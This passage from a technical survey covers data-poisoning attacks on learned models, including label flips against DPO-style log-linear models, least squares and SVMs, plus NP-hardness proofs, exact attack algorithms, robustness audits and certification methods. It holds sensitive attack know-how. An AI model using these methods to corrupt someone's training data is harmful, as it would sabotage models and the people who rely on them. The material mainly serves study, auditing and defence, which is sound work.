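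Yang and colleagues study log-linear models, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to e^(θ·ψ), where ψ is a fixed list of features of the prompt and answer and θ holds the trained weights. When two answers to the same prompt are compared, the normalizing constants cancel, leaving a logistic loss on the difference between the answers' features. Reversing a preference therefore shifts the gradient g by a fixed vector. If the features have length at most 1, this vector has length at most 2β, where β is a constant in the DPO loss. Reaching a target model θ† then takes at least ‖g(θ†)‖/(2β) flips, a bound the attacker can compute quickly.

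For a neural network, the shift has a similar formula but depends on the current weights. The attacker can still look for flips that make the gradient zero at the target, but training may not reach the target, because the loss can have other minima.

Most target weights cannot be reached exactly even in the log-linear case, because flipping some of n labels can produce at most 2ⁿ models, while the possible weights form a continuum. Yang and colleagues therefore also accept a gradient that is close to zero at the target. If the gradient's length there is at most ε, the trained weights lie within ε/m of the target, where m measures how strongly the training objective curves upward. They state that deciding whether any set of flips succeeds, exactly or within a tolerance, is NP-hard in general. The exact version is NP-hard even with a single feature. They propose two approximate attacks, one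 based on lattice reduction and one greedy.

### Exactly zero, or zero and below

In this example, the training set has six points with one feature each, x = (3, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1), all labeled +1. The victim learner is logistic regression without a constant term, so its only weight is the slope w. The attacker wants w to be exactly 0, which makes the model give every example the same score.

At w = 0, each point labeled +1 contributes −x/2 to the gradient, and the penalty contributes nothing. The features add up to 10, so the clean gradient is −5. Flipping a point's label adds its x to the gradient, so to bring the gradient to zero, the attacker must flip points whose features add up to 5, half the total.

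| Features of the flipped points | Gradient at w = 0 | Trained slope |
|---|---|---|
| none | −5 | positive |
| 3 | −2 | positive |
| 3, 2 | 0 | exactly 0 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | exactly 0 |
| 3, 2, 2 | 2 | negative |

This is the NP-complete PARTITION problem, which asks whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Any such list can serve as the features of a training set with all labels +1, and some set of flips makes the slope exactly 0 if and only if the list has an equal split. A fast method for this attack would therefore solve PARTITION quickly. The argument also works for least squares and for a linear SVM without a constant, because each loss has a gradient proportional to Σ y_i x_i at w = 0.

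An attacker who only needs a slope of 0 *or less* has a much easier problem. The training objective is convex, so its minimum lies at or below 0 exactly when the gradient at 0 is zero or positive. The flipped features must now add up to *at least* 5. Taking the largest features first reaches that total with the fewest flips, which here are 3 and 2.

In this example both attackers need two flips. If the last feature were 2 instead of 1, the total would be 11, and no group of whole numbers adds up to 5.5. No set of flips could then make the slope exactly 0, but flipping the 3 and the first two 2s would still make it negative. In one dimension, an attacker who wants to change the sign of a prediction only needs the flipped features to add up to more than half the total. The problem is hard because it requires one exact model, which few real attackers would care about.

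PARTITION is also weakly NP-hard. A computer can solve it by going through the numbers one at a time and keeping a table of every sum it can reach, with the fewest flips needed for each. For 300 points with whole-number features up to 1,000, half the total is at most 150,000, so filling the table takes about 45 million steps. Instances are hard only when the number of digits in the features grows with the dataset. A tolerance also helps, because it lets the attacker round the features to a coarser scale and use a smaller table.

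With many features, the exact attack is hard even if every feature is 0 or 1. The proof uses another NP-complete problem, exact cover by 3-sets. Given a list of three-element sets drawn from 3q elements, it asks whether some q of them contain every element exactly once. The reduction to poisoning goes as follows:

1. Give each element its own feature, and turn each set into a training point labeled +1, with a 1 for each of its three members.
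2. Add points that have a single 1, labeled +1 or −1 as needed, until Σ y_i x_i equals 2 in every feature.
3. Let the attacker flip at most q labels, with the aim of making every weight 0.

As before, the flipped vectors y_i x_i must add up to half the total. That half is now 1 in every feature, so its entries sum to 3q. A set's point contributes 3 to this sum, and an added point contributes at most 1. With only q flips, all of them must therefore be on sets' points, and the q chosen sets must contain each element exactly once. Conversely, flipping the points of any exact cover makes all the weights 0.

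Allowing a tolerance below 1 on the gradient's length leaves the attacker's problem just as hard. For logistic loss, the gradient at zero weights is a list of whole numbers after any set of flips, so its length is either 0 or at least 1.

Both proofs concern an attacker who chooses the value of every weight. An attacker who only wants to change one prediction could succeed with many different sets of weights, so neither proof establishes how hard it is to find the fewest flips that would do this to a logistic regression with many features.

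### Removing rows from least squares

Statisticians have studied a similar question for a different purpose. Suppose an economist regresses income on years of education and some controls and finds a positive coefficient for education. Broderick, Giordano and Meager proposed in 2020 asking how few rows of data one could delete to overturn such a finding. They found economics studies in which deleting less than 1 percent of the data was enough. Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, studied how quickly an algorithm can compute the minimum number of rows.

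A poisoning attacker who can only remove points faces the same problem. The problem concerns the sign of one coefficient, but a change of coordinates can turn the score at any nonzero target point into a coefficient. Results about the coefficient therefore also apply to attacks that push one target's score to zero.

Moitra and Rohatgi allow the removal of fractions of rows. If a_i is the fraction of row i that stays in the data, their problem is:

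```
minimize    n − Σ a_i,   where 0 ≤ a_i ≤ 1 for every row i
subject to  w_1 = 0 for some w that minimizes Σ a_i (w·x_i − y_i)²
```

This minimum is called the stability of the regression. It is never larger than the number of whole rows needed to reach zero, and some optimal solution splits at most d + 1 rows, where d is the number of features. Allowing rows to be split avoids the PARTITION difficulty. With one feature, the attacker removes rows in decreasing order of x_i y_i and takes only as much of the last row as needed. In the five-point example, removing x = 3 and x = 2 makes the slope exactly 0, so the stability is 2. Making the slope negative requires removing three whole rows, but only slightly more than two if rows can be split.

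The problem is manageable when there are few features. For any fixed w with w_1 = 0, the condition that w is a least-squares solution is linear in the fractions a_i, so linear programming finds the smallest removal that produces it. The attacker can then search over the other d − 1 coefficients instead of over subsets of n rows, much as the search for r can run over classifiers instead of sets of flips.

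Moitra and Rohatgi reduce the infinitely many possible values of w to a finite number of cases. They rewrite the condition on w as a family of inequalities, one for each direction u in feature space. To test one inequality, they only need to rank the rows by the product of each row's error under w and its component along u, then keep the highest-ranked rows. As w and u vary, only n^(O(d)) rankings are possible, far fewer than the n! ways to order n rows. A general algorithm for systems of polynomial inequalities then decides whether the stability is at most k, in n^(O(d³)) total time.

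This is polynomial for any fixed d, but impractical. With 500 rows and three features, n^(d³) is about 10⁷³, even if the constant hidden in the exponent is only 1.

### A lower bound that has lost its assumption

Moitra and Rohatgi also proved that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm computes the stability in time n^(o(d)), where o(d) is an exponent that grows more slowly than d, such as √d. The hypothesis is that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause requires at least one of three conditions of the form "this variable is true" or "this variable is false".

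The theorem still holds as a conditional statement, but it no longer rules out an n^(o(d)) algorithm because OpenAI has refuted the hypothesis. The refutation does not provide such an algorithm either, because the theorem shows only that an n^(o(d)) algorithm would refute the hypothesis, not the converse.

The reduction behind the theorem does not depend on the hypothesis. It starts from the problem of finding how many of n linear equations v_i·λ = c_i can hold at once, where λ is a list of unknowns. Each equation becomes a row with features (c_i, v_i) and response c_i. The coefficients (1, 0, …, 0) fit all these rows perfectly, so any least-squares solution on the rows left after some are removed must fit them perfectly too. If the first coefficient of that solution is 0, the others must solve every remaining equation. The stability therefore equals the smallest number of equations that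 a choice of λ can violate.

For example, the equations λ = 1, λ = 1 and λ = 2 become three rows:

```
features (1, 1)   response 1
features (1, 1)   response 1
features (2, 1)   response 2
```

Removing the third row allows the coefficients (0, 1), so the stability is 1. The best λ also violates one equation. Amaldi and Kann's results on linear systems apply to equations as well as inequalities, so when the number of features is unlimited, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the stability within a constant factor unless P = NP.

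This proof has a weakness when applied to real attacks. After the removal in the example, the original coefficients (1, 0) still fit the remaining rows perfectly, so least squares has many solutions. The definition counts the attack as a success if any of them has w_1 = 0. In bilevel programming this is called the optimistic convention, and it means the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. Actual software might return (1, 0), or (0.5, 0.5) if it picks the solution with the smallest weights, and the attack would then fail. The same tie occurs in every instance the reduction produces, so the proof does not cover regressions that have a unique solution.

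### Faster answers with a small error

An auditor or attacker rarely needs the exact number of rows, since, as Moitra and Rohatgi point out, a finding is fragile whether overturning it takes 1 percent or 2 percent of them. Their hardness proof does not extend to estimates with an error of εn rows, because random sampling approximates the underlying problem about equations to that accuracy in roughly (d/ε)^d steps. They give two algorithms that approximate the stability, each relying on an assumption that prevents too many rows from lying very close to a single plane.

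The first assumption, called anti-concentration, is that for every list of coefficients w, at most εn rows have an error |w·x_i − y_i| below δ times the root-mean-square error of the original regression. The algorithm divides the possible coefficients into regions where most errors keep their sign and roughly their size, and solves a linear program in each region. For constant ε, and even for extremely small δ, this takes time n^(d + O(1)). With high probability, the estimate is within 12εn + 1 rows of the true stability. For 500 rows and three features, n^d is 1.25 × 10⁸, compared with the 10⁷³ above. Because of the constant 12, however, an error of about 1 percent of the rows requires ε to be below 1/1200. The algorithm can also detect when the data violate the assumption.

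The second algorithm is faster for large datasets but needs a stronger assumption. It assumes that, for every weighted sum of the features and the response, at most εn of the n rows have a value below δ times the root mean square of that sum over all rows. The algorithm tries a grid of candidate coefficients and solves a linear program for each. It takes (√d/(εδ²))^d steps times a polynomial in n, so the power of n no longer depends on the number of features, d. It never underestimates the stability, even if the assumption fails, and if the assumption holds, it overestimates by at most 3εn + 1.

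Data from certain mixtures of bell-shaped distributions satisfy the stronger assumption, but ordinary tabular data often don't. If a yes-or-no feature is 0 in 70 percent of the rows, the sum containing only that feature is also 0 in those rows, so ε must be at least 0.7. The guarantee is then worthless, because it allows an error of up to 3εn, which is more than twice the size of the dataset.

### The defender's search is hard as well

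Hardness results for related problems can be misleading here, just as the hardness of bilevel optimization can. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies the budgeted version of row removal, where the aim is to change some quantity as much as possible by deleting at most k rows. As evidence that this is hard, the paper cites a proof that a variant, robust regression, is NP-hard. But the aim in robust regression is to delete rows so that the *remaining* rows fit as well as possible, which is closer to the task of a defender who suspects that some rows are poisoned.

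*Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2020) analyzes the defender's task for support vector machines. The defender has n points, assumes z of them are outliers, and wants to discard z points so that the widest possible margin separates the rest. The paper proves that this is NP-complete even for a one-class SVM, which separates a single group of points from the origin.

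The proof turns a 3-SAT formula with l variables into a set of points. Each variable becomes a pair of opposite points, one for "true" and one for "false", at distance 1 from the origin, and there is one extra pair. If both points of a pair remain, the origin lies halfway between them and no margin is possible. The defender may discard only l + 1 points, so they must discard one from each pair, which amounts to choosing a truth value for every variable. Each clause adds another point, which the defender has no discards left to remove. If the chosen values satisfy the clause, this point lies far enough from the origin in the right direction to leave the margin unchanged. Otherwise, it reduces the margin. The best margin is therefore 1/√(l + 1) if some choice satisfies the whole formula, and smaller if none does.

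The theorem also rules out a fully polynomial approximation scheme unless P = NP. Such a scheme gets within a factor 1 − ε of the best margin, for any ε > 0, in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε. It could tell the proof's two cases apart in polynomial time because the gap between them shrinks only in proportion to 1/(l + 1). The proof does not support the paper's stronger claim that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of 1 − ε for any given ε. With 99 variables and a typical choice of the construction's one free constant, the margins in the two cases can differ by as little as 0.04 percent. A method that always came within 1 percent of the best margin could not tell them apart, so the proof does not rule one out.

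Ding and colleagues also cite hardness results for linear regression and principal component analysis with outliers. Simonov and colleagues' result for principal component analysis rules out even constant-factor approximations, but it assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it no longer has firm support either.

As a practical defense, Ding and colleagues use DBSCAN, a clustering method that keeps points in dense regions and discards isolated ones. They assume that the clean data are dense and that the poison is sparse or sits in small clusters outside the dense regions. The points in their hardness proof lack this structure. Each point that the defender might discard has a mirror image across the origin, and only the clauses determine which of the two the defender should discard.

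## Versions of the attack that can be solved exactly and fast

Sorting finds the smallest set of label flips that changes one prediction of a least-squares model as the attacker wants. The five-point example had a single feature, but the method works with any number of features because a flip changes only a label. It also works for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ‖w‖² on large weights.

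### One prediction from least squares

Let X be the table of training features, with one row per point, and let y be the list of training labels. The trained weights and the score at the target x_t are

```
w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy
w·x_t = Σ a_i y_i,   where a_i = x_t·(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ x_i.
```

Plain least squares has λ = 0, and a feature that always equals 1 supplies the constant b. The numbers a_i depend on the features but not the labels, so the attacker computes them once.

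Suppose the clean score S is positive and the attacker wants a negative one. Point i contributes c_i = a_i y_i to S. Flipping its label turns c_i into −c_i and lowers the score by 2c_i, whatever other labels the attacker flips. The attack therefore succeeds exactly when the flipped contributions add up to more than S/2. The attacker sorts the contributions and flips the largest first until their sum passes S/2. This uses the fewest possible flips, because no set of k points has a larger sum than the k largest contributions.

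| Point | Label | Contribution without a constant | Contribution with a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | +1 | 4/19 | 12/43 |
| x = 2 | +1 | 8/19 | 20.5/43 |
| x = 3 | +1 | 12/19 | 29/43 |
| x = −1 | −1 | 4/19 | 5/43 |
| x = −2 | +1 | −8/19 | −13.5/43 |
| Score at x = 4 | | 20/19 | 53/43 |

In both versions of the five-point example, the point x = 3 contributes more than half of the score, so one flip is enough.

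Sorting takes about n log n steps, even on datasets where r is NP-hard to compute, because least squares does not have to fit every label.

In regression, shifting label i by up to Δ moves the prediction by at most Δ|a_i|, so an attacker who can shift k labels should choose those with the largest |a_i|. *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (2022) uses this to certify individual predictions exactly. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) also uses the fact that the prediction is linear in the labels, but for a classifier that takes a vote over many random relabelings of the training data. With least squares, a formula bounds the outcome of the vote without training a model on each relabeling. The resulting certificate is a lower bound on the number of flips needed to change the prediction, while sorting labels by their effect gives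 the exact number for the ordinary least-squares model.

### Support vector machines with a strong penalty

SVMs generally have no such formula, but there is an exception. Write the SVM's objective as

```
½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y_i w·x_i),
```

so that a small C means a relatively strong penalty on large weights. If C is small enough, every training score stays between −1 and 1, and no point reaches the flat part of the hinge loss. Each loss is then simply 1 − y_i w·x_i, and the minimum is at w = C Σ y_i x_i. The score at the target is again a weighted sum of the labels, so sorting works.

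*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) proves that this happens for every possible labeling if Σ_j |x_i·x_j| ≤ 1/C for each training point i. In the five-point example, the largest of these sums is 3 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 2) = 27, so any C up to 1/27 meets this condition. Flipping the label at x = 3 is also enough for these values of C.

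Their theorem also covers kernel methods, which replace the dot product with another measure of similarity between examples. With the neural tangent kernel, an SVM or ridge regression makes the same predictions as an infinitely wide neural network trained on the corresponding loss. The certificates are only approximate for networks of finite width.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, Mohgaonkar and colleagues took features from a pretrained network and added one infinitely wide layer with no nonlinear activation, which amounts to a linear classifier on those features. For some test images, they certified that flipping up to 1,000 training labels, or 2 percent of them, would not change the prediction. An earlier method by Levine and Feizi could not certify any image beyond 500 flips.

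Levine and Feizi's method splits the training data into disjoint parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. Its certificate assumes that a single label flip can change any model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead compute how many flips it takes to change each model's vote and combine these counts in polynomial time. Splitting the data more finely made their ridge regression models with the tangent kernel less robust. On CIFAR-10, the median certificate among correctly classified test images fell from 219 flips with 10 parts to 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it fell from 356 with 12 parts to 82 with 1,200.

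With several classes, the attack is still easy to compute if the attacker accepts any wrong label. For each rival class, the attacker sorts to find the fewest flips that push it past the current winner, then takes the smallest number. If a third class wins instead, the prediction has still changed. Forcing one chosen class to win is harder because it has to beat all the others at once. Mohgaonkar and colleagues state that this problem is NP-hard and compute upper and lower bounds, which were nearly equal in their experiments.

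### Total test error is hard again

An attacker who wants to raise the squared error at a single test point can sort twice, once to push the score as high as possible and once to push it as low as possible, and keep the worse result. This stops working when the aim is to raise the total squared error over many test points. Let e list the clean model's errors on the test points, and let v_i list the contributions of training label i to each of their scores. With z_i = 1 for a flipped label, the total error is

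```
‖e − 2 Σ z_i v_i‖² = ‖e‖² − 4 Σ z_i (e·v_i) + 4 Σ_i Σ_j z_i z_j (v_i·v_j).
```

The double sum makes the flips interact. Flipping labels i and j together changes the error by 8 v_i·v_j more than the sum of the two separate changes, so flips that push the test scores in the same direction reinforce each other. The attacker has to maximize a convex quadratic function over lists of 0s and 1s, which is NP-hard in general.

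A short reduction from the maximum cut problem shows that the attack itself is also NP-hard. In that problem, the goal is to divide a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

1. Turn vertex i into a training point with a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, labeled +1. Least squares without a constant then sets weight i equal to the label of vertex i.
2. For each edge between vertices i and j, add two test points with true label +1. One has a 1 in position i and a −1 in position j, and the other has these signs reversed.
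3. Let the attacker flip as many labels as they like.

If vertices i and j have the same label, both test scores are 0 and the squared errors add up to 2. If the labels differ, the scores are 2 and −2, and the squared errors add up to 1 + 9 = 10. The attacker therefore maximizes the total error by cutting as many edges as possible. In a triangle, the attacker can cut at most two edges, for a total error of 22.

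This reduction needs a separate feature for each vertex. When the number of features is fixed, the attack can be computed in polynomial time. Each flip moves the weights by a fixed vector. The total error is a convex function of the weights, so it is largest at a corner of the convex hull of the reachable weights. Each corner is the farthest reachable point in some direction, and the attacker can find the farthest point in any direction by sorting the flips. With n training points and D features, only n^(O(D)) orderings can arise.

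### Few features allow few label patterns

A small number of features also makes r easy to compute, because linear classifiers can then produce far fewer label patterns than there are sets of flips. For N points in general position in D dimensions, the number is

```
2 · Σ C(N − 1, k),   summed over k = 0, …, D.
```

In two dimensions, general position means that no three points lie on a line. The four corners of a square have 14 achievable patterns out of 16, because no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. In the plane, 100 points in general position have 9,902 achievable patterns, compared with about 10³⁰ sets of flips.

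Thomas Cover published this formula in 1965, but it does not give a way to list the patterns. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (He and Little, 2023) lists them by treating each classifier as a point in a D-dimensional space. Each training point becomes a hyperplane that separates the classifiers giving it +1 from those giving it −1. The N hyperplanes cut the space into cells, and all classifiers in a cell produce the same labels. Visiting the cells (and reversing the labels where necessary) covers every pattern and takes O(N^(D+1)) time, plus the time to evaluate each pattern.

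To compute r, the attacker includes the target as an extra point and keeps only the patterns that give it the wanted label. With 100 training points in the plane, 5,051 patterns remain. The remaining pattern that differs from the original labels in the fewest places gives r and the labels to flip.

He and Little use a shortcut to find the minimum disagreement:

1. Choose D of the N points and compute the hyperplane through them.
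2. Count the errors among the other N − D points. Points on the hyperplane don't count, because a slight nudge can put each of them on its correct side.
3. Reverse the two sides. If the first orientation made l errors, the reversed one makes N − D − l.
4. Repeat for every group of D points and keep the best result.

The shortcut works because every cell has a corner, which represents a hyperplane through D points, and moving to that corner never adds errors. It still works if the attacker adds the target to the set of points and rejects any hyperplane that puts the target strictly on the wrong side.

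For 150 points and three features, He and Little's program tests all 551,300 planes in about 1.2 seconds. On a real dataset with 283 points and three features, they found that the best linear classifier makes 65 errors, compared with 76 for logistic regression and 79 for an SVM. So r is at least 65 for any target added to that dataset. The guarantee assumes that the points are in general position, which yes-or-no features and repeated points violate.

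The running time rises steeply with the number of features. A quadratic boundary in two features is a linear boundary in five (the two features, their squares and their product), so for 100 points the number of groups to test rises from 4,950 to about 75 million. He and Little's real datasets had at most six original features. With 300 points and 16 features, there are about 1.4 × 10²⁶ hyperplanes, and a computer testing a billion per second would need more than four billion years.

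### Removing rows when there are only two groups

Removing a row is harder to analyze than flipping a label, because it changes XᵀX and therefore the influence of every remaining row. This complication disappears when the only feature is a yes-or-no variable, such as whether a person received a treatment. The least-squares slope is then the average outcome of the treated group minus that of the untreated group, and XᵀX depends only on the size of each group.

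*Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) shows how to find the fewest rows whose removal eliminates a positive slope when the only feature is a binary treatment indicator. To remove k rows, ℓ of them treated, the attacker does best by removing the ℓ treated rows with the highest outcomes and the k − ℓ untreated rows with the lowest. The attacker tries every ℓ for a given k and uses binary search to find the smallest k that works. With running totals of the sorted outcomes, the procedure takes O(n log n) time.

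The algorithm has to try every way of splitting the removals between the two groups. Suppose the treated outcomes are 10, 4 and 4, and the untreated outcomes are 0, 5 and 5. Removing a single row doesn't bring the treated average below the untreated average, and neither does removing two rows from the same group. Removing the 10 and the 0 leaves averages of 4 and 5, so the smallest successful attack removes two rows.

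Freund and Hopkins applied the method to seven randomized trials of microcredit, with between 961 and 16,560 rows each. The exact answers ranged from 1 to 15 rows, and solving all seven took less than a second. In the Mexican trial, the largest, removing a single row reverses the sign of the estimated effect.

The method also works for difference-in-differences, which compares how much a treated group and an untreated group change over time. Removing an individual deletes both their "before" and "after" measurements, and only the change between the two matters for the sign of the estimated effect. Each individual can therefore be replaced by that change, which reduces the problem to the two-group problem. In Card and Krueger's data on minimum wages and fast-food employment, changing the sign requires removing 10 of the 384 pairs of measurements. The exact method found this in less than a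 second, while a general-purpose optimizer had only narrowed the answer to between 6 and 10 after 30 minutes.

### The best single point to insert

An attacker who inserts a point chooses its features and its label, but if there is only one such point, least squares has an exact solution. Let w₀ be the clean weights and A = (XᵀX)⁻¹. Adding a point with features x₀ and label y₀ gives

```
w = w₀ + A x₀ (y₀ − x₀·w₀) / (1 + x₀·A x₀).
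```

The factor y₀ − x₀·w₀ is the clean model's error on the new point. Larger features give the point more influence, but they also increase the denominator.

Li, Lai and Cui, in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, study an attacker who wants to lower or raise one coefficient as much as possible, with the length of the combined list (x₀, y₀) at most η. The change in the coefficient is a ratio of two quadratic functions. This is not a convex problem, but they convert it into an eigenvalue problem for a matrix with exactly one negative and one positive eigenvalue. The corresponding eigenvectors give the best points for lowering and raising the coefficient, and the largest possible changes are

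```
η² (−c·h ± ‖c‖ √(½ + ‖h‖²)),
where c = Ga, h = Gw₀ and G = (2I + 2η²A)^(−1/2).
```

Here a is the column of A for the chosen coefficient. The derivation works for any vector a, so setting a = A x_t gives the best point for changing the score at a target x_t.

In the five-point example with η² = 18, the attacker could insert x = 3 with label −3, which changes the slope from 5/19 to −0.143. The formula gives a minimum slope of −0.146, which the attacker reaches by inserting a point at about x = 2.77 with label −3.21. One point is enough here because labels can take any real value. With labels of ±1 and features between −3 and 3, the attacker needed two.

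The closed form no longer applies if the attacker also wants to change the other coefficients as little as possible. The objective then becomes a ratio of fourth-degree polynomials, for which Li and colleagues use a relaxation.

### Flips that are optimal for one training step

Training usually proceeds in small gradient steps, and the best label flips for a single step are easy to find. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) considers a model that several computers train together. An attacker controls some of the examples, sees the current weights and can choose new flips at every step.

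The attacker picks a direction Δ, such as the honest gradient, and tries to make the poisoned gradient point away from it by minimizing their dot product. In logistic regression, flipping label i adds the fixed vector y_i x_i to the summed gradient, so it adds y_i Δ·x_i to the dot product (before averaging), whatever the other flips are. The attacker flips the labels with the most negative values of y_i Δ·x_i, up to the budget. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that this is optimal for a single training step when the server averages the gradients, both for two classes and for more.

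A sequence of such choices need not be optimal over the whole run. Each step changes the weights and therefore the gradients at all later steps, so the flips that do the most damage now may reduce the damage the attacker can do later. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi describe the full problem as combinatorial and leave globally optimal flipping to future work. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the step-by-step attack generally reduced accuracy more than the same number of random flips. The attacker they assume is more powerful than one who poisons a fixed dataset once, before training begins.

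### Regression on the positions of sorted keys

Some databases use linear regression to predict where a key lies in a sorted list, then search near the predicted position. The model's feature is the key, and its label is the key's rank. Inserting one key raises the rank of every larger key by one, so it can change many labels.

In *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026) study an attacker who inserts whole-number keys between the smallest and largest existing ones to maximize the mean squared training error. They prove that the best single key to insert is always next to an existing key. As the new key moves across a gap, the error only rises, only falls, or falls and then rises, so it is largest at one end of the gap. With n existing keys, the attacker needs to test at most 2(n − 1) positions.

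Repeating the best single insertion is not always optimal. Sato and colleagues give the example of the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39:

| Inserted keys | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| none | 0.128 |
| 12 (best single key) | 0.298 |
| 12, then 10 (greedy) | 0.560 |
| 37 and 38 (best pair) | 0.602 |

They prove that in an optimal attack every inserted key touches an existing key, either directly or through an unbroken run of other inserted keys. For λ insertions into n keys, this leaves at most C(2n − 2 + λ, λ) candidates. This bound is 91 for two insertions into the seven keys above, but more than 10¹⁷⁰ for 100 insertions into 1,000 keys.

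For larger budgets, Sato and colleagues restrict the search to at most three blocks of inserted keys, one at each end of the range and one in between. The best such attack takes O(nλ³) time to find. It matched the true optimum in all 3,000 small cases they tested, though they do not prove that it always does. The greedy attack reached at least 93.3 percent of the optimal error in the same cases. They also derived an upper bound on the error that is fast to compute and was never more than 9.2 percent above the optimum.

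## Integer programming for exact attacks on small datasets

When an attack has no fast exact method, the attacker can write it as an integer program and give it to a general-purpose solver. An integer program is an optimization problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Label flips and row removals fit this format because each is a yes-or-no choice. The solver takes exponential time in the worst case, but it can often rule out large groups of choices at once, and if it finishes, its answer is provably optimal.

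### Branch and bound

The commercial solver Gurobi and the open-source solver SCIP both use branch and bound. Suppose the attacker wants the fewest label flips, and δ_i is 1 if label i flips and 0 if it does not. The solver starts with a relaxation, an easier problem in which each δ_i may take any value from 0 to 1. The relaxation allows every real attack and many impossible ones, so its minimum is a lower bound on the number of flips. If some δ_i is a fraction in the solution, the solver branches by creating one subproblem with δ_i = 0 and another with δ_i = 1, then relaxes and solves each.

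The solver keeps the best attack it has found so far, called the incumbent. If the incumbent uses 10 flips and the relaxation of some subproblem has a minimum of 9.2, every attack in that subproblem needs at least 10 flips, so the solver can discard the subproblem without searching it.

The incumbent's value is therefore an upper bound on the minimum, and the lowest bound among the remaining subproblems is a lower bound. When the two are equal, the incumbent is optimal. If time runs out first, the incumbent is still a valid attack, and the lower bound still certifies that no attack can achieve a smaller value. When the attacker maximizes damage instead, the incumbent gives the lower bound and the highest bound among the remaining subproblems gives the upper bound.

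### A program for r

Gupta and colleagues compute r with a mixed-integer linear program, which is "mixed" because the weights can be any real numbers:

```
(1)  minimize    Σ δ_i
(2)  subject to  y_t(w·x_t + b) ≥ ε
(3)              y_i(w·x_i + b) + Mδ_i ≥ ε            for every i
(4)              y_i(w·x_i + b) − M(1 − δ_i) ≤ −ε     for every i
(5)              δ_i = 0 or 1                         for every i
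```

Line (1) counts the flips. Line (2) requires the classifier to give the target the attacker's label. It uses "at least ε", where ε is a small positive constant, instead of "greater than zero" because solvers cannot handle strict inequalities.

Line (3) is a big-M constraint, which the binary variable δ_i can switch off. If δ_i = 0, the classifier must fit the original label of point i. If δ_i = 1, the large constant M on the left satisfies the inequality whatever the score is. Line (4) applies when δ_i = 1 and makes the classifier disagree with the point's original label. Minimizing the number of flips would tend to produce this result even without line (4).

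In the five-point example without a constant b, r is 4. Let ε = 1 and M = 10. Line (2) then requires −4w ≥ 1, so w is at most −1/4. The relaxation reaches its minimum of 0.625 flips at w = −1/4, and r must be a whole number, so it is at least 1. The solver then branches on the label at x = 1. Keeping this label would require w ≥ 1, which is impossible, so the label must flip, and line (4) then requires w ≤ −1. The labels at x = 2 and x = 3 must flip for the same reason.

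| Labels the solver has flipped | Minimum of the relaxation | Proven lower bound on r |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.625 | 1 |
| x = 1 | 1.9 | 2 |
| x = 1, 2 | 2.6 | 3 |
| x = 1, 2, 3 | 3.2 | 4 |

The classifier w = −1 disagrees with four labels, so the search ends after three branchings, without going through all 32 sets of flips.

The search was short because one branch was always impossible. With noisy data and many features, both branches usually remain possible for a long time, and a large M makes the relaxation very weak. If M is 1,000, a misclassified point with a score of −1 counts as only about 0.001 flips in the relaxation. A hundred such points add up to 0.1 flips, which shows only that at least one label must flip.

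An M that is too small excludes classifiers with large scores and can make r look larger than it is. Gupta and colleagues set M to 1,000 and ε to 10⁻¹⁰. Rescaling the weights does not change any label, so these settings exclude only classifiers whose largest score is more than about 10¹³ times their smallest. But solvers allow tiny constraint violations. Moreira Costa and colleagues, for example, ran SCIP with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The all-zero classifier violates lines (2) and (3) by only 10⁻¹⁰, so a solver with that tolerance could accept it as an attack with no flips. This error can only make the reported minimum too low, so the result is still a valid lower bound, though it may be weaker than necessary.

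### ROBUSTRANGE

Solving this program for a whole dataset works only when the dataset is small. For larger ones, Gupta and colleagues built ROBUSTRANGE, which computes lower and upper bounds on r.

The lower bound comes from dividing the training data at random into disjoint pieces, solving the program for each piece with the same target, and adding up the answers. The classifier that achieves r on the full dataset also gives the target the desired label, so on each piece it makes at least as many errors as that piece's minimum. The sum therefore cannot exceed r, but it can be far below r because each piece may use a different classifier.

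Small pieces often contribute nothing. With d features and a constant, a linear classifier can give any combination of labels to d + 1 points in general position. If a piece has at most d points, adding the target gives at most d + 1, so some classifier fits them all without any flips. Gupta and colleagues used between 20 and 1,000 pieces, depending on the dataset. Even with 20, each piece of Fashion-MNIST (10,800 pictures of clothing with 784 features each) has only 540 points, fewer than the number of features.

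For the upper bound, ROBUSTRANGE adds m + 1 copies of the target with the wanted label to the m training points and trains a linear classifier on the combined set. If the classifier gives the target the wanted label, the number of original labels it gets wrong is an upper bound on r. This bound would equal r if training minimized the number of errors, but ordinary training minimizes a convex loss, so the tool trains ten classifiers and keeps the one with the fewest errors.

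Gupta and colleagues tested the tool on 15 datasets. The table gives averages over all targets for eight of them. "BOW" features represent which words a text contains, and "BERT" features come from a pretrained language model. The last column gives the share of targets that received the wanted label after the researchers flipped the labels counted in the upper bound and retrained the model.

| Dataset | Features | Training points | Lower bound | Upper bound | Success after retraining |
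|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 17% |
| Letters | 16 | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.2 | 55% |
| SST (BOW) | 300 | 6,920 | 0.96 | 1,758 | 99% |
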